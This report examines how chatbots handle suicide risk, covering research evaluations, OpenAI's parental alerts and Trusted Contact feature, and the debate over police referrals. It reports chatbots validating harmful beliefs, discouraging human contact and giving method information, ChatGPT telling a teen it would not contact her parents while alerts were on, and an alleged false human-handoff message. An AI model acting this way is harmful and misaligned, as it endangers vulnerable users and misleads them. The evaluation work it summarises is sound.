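The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it, and every chatbot improved. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest rate, at 7.5%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash still failed 43.6% of the time.

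The gains were very uneven. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. But the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the instruction, and their failure rate when self-harm came up stayed close to 75%. Telling a chatbot the user's age helped it avoid what the instruction warned against, but did little to help it notice a teenager hinting at suicide.

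Some of the limits also failed more often when the simulated teenager pushed back. Failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instruction and by 9.9 points with it.

Mock and colleagues also examined the written reasoning that nine of the chatbots produced before replying, which is relevant to OpenAI's case for routing messages to reasoning models. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it noted the risk but did not plan every step the criteria required, 58% failed. When it noted the risk and planned all of the steps, 14% failed. Some cases in the last group may have been easier, but the pattern suggests that sending a message to a reasoning model is not enough if the model recognises danger and then does too little about it.

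Sometimes the chatbot deliberately skipped a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. The grading model marked 68% of these replies as failures. A clinician might want the chatbot to try again, while a teenager might feel this ignored a clear "no". The failure rate can't settle this disagreement about the teenager's autonomy.

A chatbot counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so headline figures such as 43.3% are not the chance that a single conversation goes wrong. The grading model matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the replies themselves, agreement was a more modest 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

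The researchers also reached the models through APIs, the connections that software developers use, so they did not test ChatGPT for Teens with all its safeguards. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that ChatGPT for Teens often warned parents too late or not at all, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*.

### Warning signs spread across a conversation

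People in distress often mention it in passing while asking for help with something else. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether chatbots detect such mentions. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. All used the same everyday conversation, with the user asking for help with things like cooking and replying to a friend.

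Each scenario contained five warning signs, such as poor sleep or withdrawing from friends. The researchers either put all five in the user's 21st message or spread them across the first 21 messages. They compared the chatbot's reply to the 21st message with the response the support workers expected, which ranged from gently suggesting help to dealing with the danger before the task. The tests ran in June and July 2026 and produced more than 7,400 conversations.

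| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the conversations where the signs were spread out, so it ignored the user less often than one might infer from the 3% figure. The support workers usually wanted a firmer response, and they hardly lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out.

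This is a problem for any safeguard that responds only to an obvious crisis. Routing conversations based on signs of acute distress would do little for a user who mentions not sleeping in one message and not eating five messages later. Peart and colleagues argue that OpenAI's reported gains have the same weakness because they come from conversations where the distress is clear.

The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. ChatGPT itself may therefore do better, especially if it uses safety summaries or a reasoning model. A Claude model graded the replies, but its scores closely matched the first author's hand scores on 80 of them, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the Claude models' wide lead.

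### Companion apps and open talk of suicide

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots through the interfaces that ordinary users see. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, compared two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. On Character.AI they tried three characters: a best friend, a therapist and a bully.

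A language model played six people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The researchers collected 960 conversations in which each side wrote 20 messages. A second model marked harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief, discouraging human contact or giving information about methods. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five instances of such behaviour.

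| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did worse than the bully character, so users can't judge a chatbot's safety by a reassuring label. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm, which shows that recognising the danger was not enough to prevent harm. Even the two safest chatbots did at least one harmful thing in nearly half of their conversations.

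The chatbots differed more when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. The share of GPT-5.5 conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. The companion apps also produced more harmful instances, including more encouragement and information about methods.

The exact percentages are less certain than the gap between the products. Six experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their review did not test whether the grading model applied them correctly. The simulated users also lived in Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, the local variety of English, which some chatbots may handle worse than others.

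GPT-5.5 ranked near the top in the Singapore test but almost always fell short in the Oxford team's conversations, where the warning signs were scattered. The two teams scored responses and accessed the model differently, but the most likely reason for the gap is that users in the Singapore test talked about suicide openly. GPT-5.5 seems to respond fairly well once someone describes a suicide plan, but much less well when someone asking what to cook mentions that they have stopped sleeping.

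## Alerts to parents

OpenAI can alert a parent about a teenager's conversations only if the two have linked their ChatGPT accounts. It introduced linking and alerts in September 2025. The alerts at first covered signs of self-harm, and OpenAI has since added eating disorders and some cases of violence. The parent learns that something may be wrong but can't read the chat.

### Linking the accounts

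To link their ChatGPT accounts, either the parent or the teenager invites the other by email or text message, and the other person has to accept. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so only one parent gets the alerts even if the parents live apart.

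Linking also lets the parent set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off features such as memory, voice and image generation. Alerts are on by default, but OpenAI may not be able to send them for the first few hours after linking.

Either the parent or the teenager can undo the link at any time, which also ends the alerts. If the teenager does it, OpenAI tells the parent. That seems a sensible compromise for most families, but in a home where a parent checks the child's phone every night, the notice could start the argument the teenager hoped to avoid.

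The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older. OpenAI notifies both the parent and the user, so a parent would at least find out if the system mistook a 16-year-old for an adult.

### From the flag to the alert

OpenAI lists three reasons for an alert:

- Reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm.
- Reviewers find behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health problem.
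- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

In the first two cases, staff review the flagged conversation before anyone contacts the parent. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the reviewers were full-time employees and the company aimed to notify parents "within an hour of the prompt", according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI says its review process for deactivated accounts may differ.

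Jonas counted the hour from the teenager's message, so it has to cover the automated flag, any wait for a reviewer and the reviewer's decision. When the feature launched, OpenAI was expected to take hours to alert parents after a flag, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. One hour is also ambitious given the backlog the former investigator described, though that backlog may not have affected the team that handles parental alerts.

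The alert arrives by email, text message or push notification. It briefly describes the type of concern and, where available, lists sources of support. It includes no quotations from the chat, and OpenAI's support staff can't give parents a transcript. OpenAI advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgement and help them contact a professional or a crisis line.

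Leaving the transcript out of an alert preserves some of the teenager's confidentiality. A mother might learn that her son has written about self-harm without learning what he wrote about her, or about a boy at school. But she then has very little information for deciding whether to wait for the weekend or drive him to a hospital.

In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be wrong but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. This argument is easier to defend for alerts to parents than for reports to police, because a false alarm may lead only to an awkward conversation in a caring family, although it could do far more harm in a violent one.

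### When OpenAI can't reach a parent

Altman promised that OpenAI would contact the authorities in such emergencies. Two weeks later, the company launched parental controls and said it was still working out how and when it would contact the authorities.

Fox News also quoted Altman that month as saying it was "very reasonable" to call the authorities in such cases. But ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that the company had released no final decision or written policy, and that it remained unclear which authorities it might call and at what threshold.

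OpenAI tells parents on its current help page to call emergency services themselves if someone may be in immediate danger. It does not mention any point at which its own staff would call. The company may have an internal procedure for this, but a family reading the page could not rely on one.

OpenAI would also have to decide how long to wait for a response before concluding that it is "unable to reach a parent". An email or text sent at night can go unread until morning, so a short wait would send police to homes where a parent was asleep.

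### What OpenAI added in 2026

On 13 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would alert parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI did not intend the alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger, according to an update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its launch post.

Unlike the self-harm alert, this alert depends on a ban. If a conversation about violence worries a reviewer but does not justify a ban, the parent presumably gets no alert. OpenAI's October plan to notify parents of suspensions would partly fill that gap, since a suspension is temporary and can come earlier than a ban.

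OpenAI consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, about the July change. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, said that telling a parent about a serious concern, "with a route to more context", is a critical first step. OpenAI offers parents only a limited route, since they can contact its support team with questions but can't see what their child wrote.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, it said it would add the eating-disorder alerts in the coming weeks, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. They went live on 10 September. Families without linked accounts still do not get alerts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI meant the teenage version to be safe even without parental controls, so these families have to rely on the chatbot's own answers for protection.

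Other companies also have parental controls or teen accounts. Fortune compared OpenAI's approach to Meta's teen accounts on Instagram, which have stricter limits on content, chats and privacy than ordinary accounts. Restricting what a teenager can see and do is different from telling a parent about a crisis. The companion app Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, six months before OpenAI, and Axios described the two companies' controls as similar.

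### Common Sense Media's tests

On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published *ChatGPT for Teens*, the most detailed outside test of these alerts. The institute rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safety features work.

The testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. They used accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17, plus several registered to 19-year-olds. They ran a separate experiment to find out what triggers an alert.

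For that experiment, they created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account before the first message. The testers played four teenagers:

- Amara, 14, who is thinking about suicide and lives with an abusive father
- Priya, 13, who has a history of self-harm
- Vivian, 17, who has had residential treatment for an eating disorder and is restricting food again
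- Elise, 16, who has been purging for a year and hiding it from her family

The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

The institute did receive four alerts in its wider testing, in which testers used the same accounts to discuss many mental health conditions over several weeks. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from a 13-year-old's account and received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another 13-year-old's account and received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both of the later alerts arrived within an hour of testing on their respective subjects.

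Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not have told whether the child had written the message that afternoon or the previous week. OpenAI also sent no further alerts when the testers kept writing about the same subjects.

Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of the first account's prompts and 251 of the second's warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The four alerts can't be compared directly with those 792 prompts, because one alert could reasonably cover a whole conversation, and a prompt may call for a hotline number without justifying a message to a parent. The three-day delay is a clearer failure, because even an accurate alert could have come too late.

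### No alerts or four alerts

News reports described these results differently. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* reported the two tests separately, with no alerts on the new accounts and four in the broader testing. Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* merged them, reporting that only "a handful" of alerts followed discussions of up to an hour. KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* (2026) overstated the results in its summary, which said the chatbot "doesn't alert parents" about suicide and self-harm.

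OpenAI disputed the test of the new accounts. While reviewing the draft, it told the institute that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before a parent could receive alerts, and it later updated its help page to mention a delay. It also told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed messages. In its public statement, the company said "the bulk" of the testing may have happened before parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

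The institute checked its accounts and replied that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion. It did not publish how many accounts fell into each group, or how long each had been linked when the conversation began. Those details would do much to settle the dispute. If several accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still triggered no alert, the linking delay can't be the whole explanation.

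OpenAI's objection also doesn't apply to most of the assessment. Testing that ran for weeks continued well past any three-hour delay, and the quality of the chatbot's replies about depression doesn't depend on whether alerts can be sent. The delay still matters to families, because a father who links accounts out of fear for his daughter may get no alerts for the first few hours.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. That is plausible, but its accounts also differed in other ways. Those that produced alerts were paid and had hundreds of earlier prompts, while those that produced none were new and free. The institute also warned that parents might get no alert when a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months of homework makes a first disclosure. That concern is reasonable, but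 the institute did not test such an account.

The institute compared ChatGPT with mental health apps made for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. A phone call is also more likely than an email to wake a sleeping parent. The institute accepted that a global chatbot might work differently from a specialised app.

The Youth AI Safety Institute receives part of its funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute says it has complete editorial independence. OpenAI reviewed the draft for factual errors but had no control over the findings, and the funding would in any case give the institute a reason to be lenient. Common Sense Media also has an interest in the findings. It sponsored Adam's Law, the California statute that will require parental alerts from July 2027, and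 a poor result for OpenAI's voluntary alerts supports Common Sense Media's case for regulation.

An earlier test had also found problems. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit that OpenAI joined the following year, tried the earlier parental controls with a simulated teenager. It found weaknesses, including delayed enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain*.

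### Fewer hotline referrals

When no alert goes out, the chatbot's reply may be the only response a teenager gets. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis response. The testers sent them from 13-year-olds' linked accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
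|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline referrals was very uneven. They dropped from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. For substance use, they rose from 4% to 58%.

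ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Nearly all of its earlier replies to these prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in physical danger, but only 13% of its later replies did. A clinician would want to know, for example, whether someone who mentions pills has already taken any.

Clinicians who reviewed the replies often judged their content good. ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories for a 13-year-old who was restricting food, recognised near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as dangerous, and told her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. It also directed teenagers to a trusted adult more often than before. Unlike an alert to parents, this advice lets the teenager decide whether to tell an adult.

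The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, and the institute acknowledged that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model in the meantime. So the figures can't show that the teenage version itself caused the decline. The institute also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

The testers also checked what happens when a young teenager signs up as a 19-year-old. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics like puberty, middle-school homework and summer camp, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

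Seven days may be too short for age prediction, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened the system. But a child who types "I'm 13" gives the company better evidence of her age than her login times do. Until OpenAI recognises her as a teenager, she doesn't get the teenage safeguards, and her parents presumably don't get any alerts.

Teenagers can get around some parental settings as well. The testers escaped quiet hours by changing the time zone on the device.

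### The case for telling a parent

Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 at age 29, had told ChatGPT how bad things were. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg's family, best friend and therapist did not know. Rottenberg was an adult, so a parental alert would not have applied to her, but a 15-year-old could also hide a crisis from the people around them.

A parent can also do things that a chatbot can't, such as staying in the room, locking away medicines or taking the child to a doctor. The argument for alerts may be even stronger for eating disorders, because a parent can act on a warning over weeks of family meals. Elise, the fictional 16-year-old in the tests, ate more in front of her family to deflect suspicion, so her parents would have had little reason to worry without an alert.

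*Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable children, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, showed each participant two or three invented messages from young people in trouble, with replies from real chatbots. Most participants thought a chatbot should lead a child to people who could help, and they criticised flat refusals for leaving the child with nowhere to turn.

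### When the parent is the danger

The same practitioners warned that the nearest adult is not always safe. One objected to a chatbot that told a hungry child to talk to a parent, because the parent's addiction might be the reason the family had no food. Another said that urging a pregnant teenager to tell her parents could be "life-threatening" in some communities. When a chatbot advised a child to speak to her mother, one practitioner thought the advice could be very dangerous, but another endorsed it.

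These interviews were about a chatbot's advice, but the objection applies even more strongly to alerts. A girl who knows her father is violent can ignore advice to talk to him, but she can't stop an alert that a reviewer has decided to send. Discussing OpenAI's feature for notifying a chosen contact, Cha and colleagues similarly warn that a guardian who monitors a user could be the person causing the harm.

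Common Sense Media's test shows how hard this is. Amara's father was abusive and her mother was dead. One of the testers' messages, which fits her story, said her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, and perhaps it was, since she was also asking for help planning her suicide. But alerting her father might have put her in greater danger.

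A reviewer who read the whole conversation would see the problem, but OpenAI's help page mentions no other recipient for such cases and no rule for withholding an alert. Cha and colleagues suggest that chatbots could direct young people to vetted services such as crisis lines or youth charities. That would avoid involving the father, but someone at the service would still have to find out where Amara was and whether she was safe.

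Gay and transgender teenagers whose parents don't know face a related risk. The alert leaves out the chat, so it would not reveal a teenager's sexuality or gender identity. But a parent who receives it will naturally ask what is wrong, and some will demand to see the phone. A teenager who had written about self-harm because he was afraid of coming out would then have to choose between lying to his parents and coming out to them that night.

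### Teenagers who stop confiding

Alerts may also discourage teenagers from confiding in a chatbot at all. Cha and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Carlisle and others, who found that worries about confidentiality may deter adolescents from seeing a doctor. The study was qualitative, so it can help explain why teenagers stay silent but not how many do. Seeing a doctor also requires an appointment, while a teenager can message ChatGPT from bed. The effect could be weaker for chatbots, or stronger if much of their appeal is that nobody else will know.

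One practitioner in the Microsoft interviews saw the same risk in how chatbots describe help. The practitioner objected to a reply explaining that school staff must report certain dangers to the authorities, saying it was true but would probably scare a child out of seeking help.

ChatGPT's replies can make the problem worse. On a 16-year-old's account linked to a parent's, it told one of Common Sense Media's testers that it would not contact the user's parents, even though alerts were on. This was narrowly accurate, because OpenAI's staff, not the chatbot, decide whether to send alerts. A teenager is unlikely to make that distinction. If an alert followed, she would have good reason to think the chatbot had lied, and she might trust the next offer of help less.

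OpenAI could tell teenagers with linked accounts in advance, and plainly, what might lead to an alert and what their parents would see. Some teenagers would then hold back, but the others would at least know what they were agreeing to when they confided in ChatGPT.

### Families that never link

Parents get no alerts about a teenager unless their accounts are linked. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the company does not check for it at sign-up.

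The families that link accounts may also not be the ones that most need alerts. Cha and colleagues, citing a 2017 meta-analysis, write that the young people at highest risk are the least likely to take part in research that requires a parent's consent. Linking accounts requires a willing parent and a willing teenager, so it could easily miss the same young people, and the teenagers who accept a parent's invitation may already have someone to talk to.

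Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI create notifications or support for teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's, or make linking a condition of using ChatGPT. Requiring linking would bring in many parents who have never heard of the feature. It would also shut out teenagers who can't safely ask a parent, and some of them would sign up as adults instead. Judging by the institute's tests, OpenAI might not notice for at least a week, and in the meantime those teenagers would have fewer protections than they do now.

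### Whether alerts prevent harm

OpenAI has published no safety data for individual features of ChatGPT for Teens, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many alerts it has sent, how many were mistaken or what parents did next. The institute measured whether alerts arrived, but it used fictional teenagers and no parent had to respond.

The best argument that alerts could save lives is that they can reach parents while a suicidal crisis is still at its most dangerous. A letter quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* says that the most dangerous suicidal crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours and that human connection during that time can prevent deaths. If so, an alert within an hour leaves a parent most of that period to help, while one that takes three days may arrive after it has ended. The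 argument still depends on the parent reading the message and responding well.

OpenAI could learn more by asking parents, some weeks after an alert, whether it was justified and whether the teenager got help. It should ask teenagers separately, since a parent who reacted violently is unlikely to report it. OpenAI's own records would be hard to interpret, because a teenager who stops mentioning self-harm after an alert may be recovering or may have moved to a chatbot her parents don't know about.

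## Adults at risk of suicide

Adults have no linked parent for OpenAI to alert, and the company has been reluctant to call anyone else. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was "currently" not reporting self-harm cases to the police, and gave privacy as its only reason. Opponents of police involvement rely mainly on other arguments, that police visits can harm suicidal people or lead them to hide their thoughts.

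### Whether the 2025 policy still holds

OpenAI does not appear to have dropped this policy for adults, but it has not clearly restated it. The exception Altman announced in September 2025 covers only under-18s. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI mentions police reports only for threats to others. For users who may be suicidal, it says ChatGPT offers crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs them to seek emergency help themselves.

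OpenAI's privacy policy allows broader disclosure than its safety post. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, analysed 27 public documents from six American AI companies. They found that OpenAI still reserves the right to share personal information with governments for the safety of its users and the public. That could cover a suicidal user, and OpenAI does not say which document takes precedence. OpenAI also gave no breakdown of its third-quarter total of police referrals, as Bot Mutiny noted, so outsiders can't rule out that some concerned self-harm.

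The other five companies have not made even this limited commitment. Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic say they may share a user's information with the police or government agencies, and they don't limit this to cases of harm to others. Google and xAI don't specify who might receive the information. The documents neither show that these companies report suicidal users nor rule it out.

### How Trusted Contact works

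OpenAI's main addition for adults is Trusted Contact, an optional feature that notifies someone the user has chosen in advance. The company raised the idea in its August 2025 post, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said in February that it was coming soon. The rollout began on 7 May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, in ChatGPT's settings.
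2. That person has a week to accept the invitation. The feature does not work until they do.
3. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
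5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets an email, text message or in-app notice.

The notice says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. It links to expert guidance but includes no details from the chat.

The warning gives users a chance to explain the situation to their contact in their own words, but it may not let them stop the notice. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI does not say whether doing so after the warning affects a case already under review.

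ChatGPT's trusted contact feature is available in most countries, but only on personal accounts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. OpenAI says on its help page that the feature is not an emergency service and warns users not to rely on it alone, because a contact may not respond right away.

### A feature that users have to find

Some users may not know that Trusted Contact exists, which would limit how many people it can help. NPR (2026) reported in September that its reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When the reporter asked the chatbot about it in voice mode, it suggested that she was thinking of another app and acknowledged the feature only after she insisted.

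OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode. In typed conversations, ChatGPT may suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and serious distress, which is a poor time to ask someone to set up a new feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, tried the setup and found it simple, but said it might have been harder if she had been very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

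OpenAI claimed "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures. If a tenth of users had named a contact, about 1.6 million of the estimated 1.8 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would still have nobody for OpenAI to notify. This assumes that people in crisis were as likely as other users to have named a contact.

NPR tested how easily people could find the feature, and Whiteside tested the setup, but neither tested whether a notice arrives in a crisis. That matters because some of OpenAI's parental alerts, which have the same one-hour target, reached Common Sense Media's testers hours or days late.

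### Consent given in advance

A company that notifies a trusted contact is following the user's own earlier instruction, unlike one that reports the user to the police. But the user may have changed their mind since giving it.

Ethicists call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Trusted Contact is a weak version because the user can cancel it. The option to cancel protects someone who has fallen out with the contact, or who named a controlling partner under pressure, but it also lets a person who has decided to die remove the contact first.

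Some of the people most likely to need such an arrangement want one. Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people from their peer support groups, who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts. Participants liked the idea of choosing somebody in advance, "while they were thinking clearly", as Whiteside put it. But they had already joined a support group, and people who have told no one about their suicidal thoughts may feel differently.

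Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never disclosed their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to sign up. She told NPR that many people seriously considering suicide believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who believes this has a reason not to ask a friend to be on call.

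Sophie Rottenberg's family and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her conversations with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The chatbot recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Trusted Contact did not exist when she died in February 2025, and to use it she would probably have had to choose one of the people she was hiding her thoughts from.

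### The case against sending the police

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes objections to "active rescue", the practice of sending emergency services to a person in danger, sometimes against their wishes. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote the primer for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, after consulting clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal crises. Some of these people said that emergency intervention could be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold.

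This testimony identifies real risks, but Saltz and Leibowicz give no figures for how often police visits lead to injury or unwanted hospitalisation, or how often the visits prevent a death.

Fear of these outcomes may do harm even when no officer comes. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Richards and others for the finding that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to conceal suicidal thoughts from clinicians. If users hid their thoughts from ChatGPT for the same reason, the chatbot would be less likely to offer a crisis line, and OpenAI's reviewers would have no basis for notifying a trusted contact or calling the police.

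Suicide is also very hard to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Police who visited all hundred would visit 96 or 97 people who would have survived that period anyway. Someone who describes a plan for tonight is presumably in more immediate danger than the typical person in Litman's high-risk group.

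If OpenAI reported 1% of the estimated 1.8 million people a week, police would receive about 18,000 reports a week from that company alone, each of which could lead to a visit.

A policy that prevented some suicides could also cause others. Suppose police visited 1,000 high-risk people, 35 of whom would otherwise have died, and prevented a fifth of those deaths, or seven. If the policy also made other users afraid to mention suicidal thoughts, and eight of them died who would otherwise have got help, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. These effects are invented, and nobody yet knows the real ones for chatbots.

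### Facebook's suicide detection

In 2017 Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos, and its staff could ask emergency services to check on a user. The legal scholar Mason Marks criticised automated suicide prediction in a 2019 article. Cheon and colleagues report that he warned that detection on social media could lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation.

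His warning applies to chatbots too, but the comparison is imperfect. People usually write Facebook posts for others to read, so a friend might see a worrying one and call. Nobody else sees a conversation with ChatGPT, so users have a stronger claim to confidentiality, and the company's staff may be the only people who know that someone is in danger.

### The case for telling someone

The argument that suicidal crises are often brief applies to adults as well as teenagers. Someone who gets through the worst day or two may no longer want to die, while a death can't be undone. An unwanted night in hospital is a serious harm, but most people would judge it less serious than a death.

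Saltz and Leibowicz add that people can move towards a crisis and back towards stability within a single conversation. This strengthens the case for getting someone through the worst moment, but it also means an officer who arrives an hour later may find a person no longer in acute danger.

Some crisis hotlines call the police when they judge the danger to be imminent, so ChatGPT may refer a user to a service that would do what OpenAI says it won't. There is a good reason to treat hotlines and OpenAI differently, because a hotline worker can question the caller before deciding. But a company that relies on services that occasionally send help without consent can't easily argue that doing so is always wrong.

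Some bereaved families say their relatives were waiting for help. Karen Enneking sued OpenAI over the death of her son Joshua in August 2025. ChatGPT had told him it would escalate imminent suicide plans for police intervention, according to *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing her. On the day he died, he spent hours describing his plans to the chatbot, and nobody came. Joshua, who was 26, had earlier asked what kinds of messages would prompt a human review, according to *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o* in Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian group Focus on the Family.

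If this account is right, OpenAI's privacy argument did not apply to him, because he wanted someone to come. A company can get help to a user who asks for it and still refuse to send the police to users who don't want them.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about a handoff to a human when no human took over, according to a summary of their complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Their suit asks for mandatory reporting to emergency contacts whenever users express suicidal thoughts, NBC Palm Springs reported. That threshold is much lower than Trusted Contact's and would cover many people with no plan to act.

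OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on the lawsuits, arguing that initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

Even a contact who responds at once may not know what to do. Wilcox told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to reach someone trained in assessing suicide risk. A friend or police officer may not have that training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT, which would be closer to what Wilcox describes. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending self-harm cases to crisis support or emergency services and keeping police referrals for threats to others.

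### Whether a person in crisis is choosing freely

People who favour intervention doubt that a wish to die during a crisis reflects what the person really wants. Lockman's account supports them. A woman who thinks her family would be better off without her is relying on a belief that her family could probably correct if they knew. The participants in Whiteside's focus groups also seem to accept that they can't always think clearly, since they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

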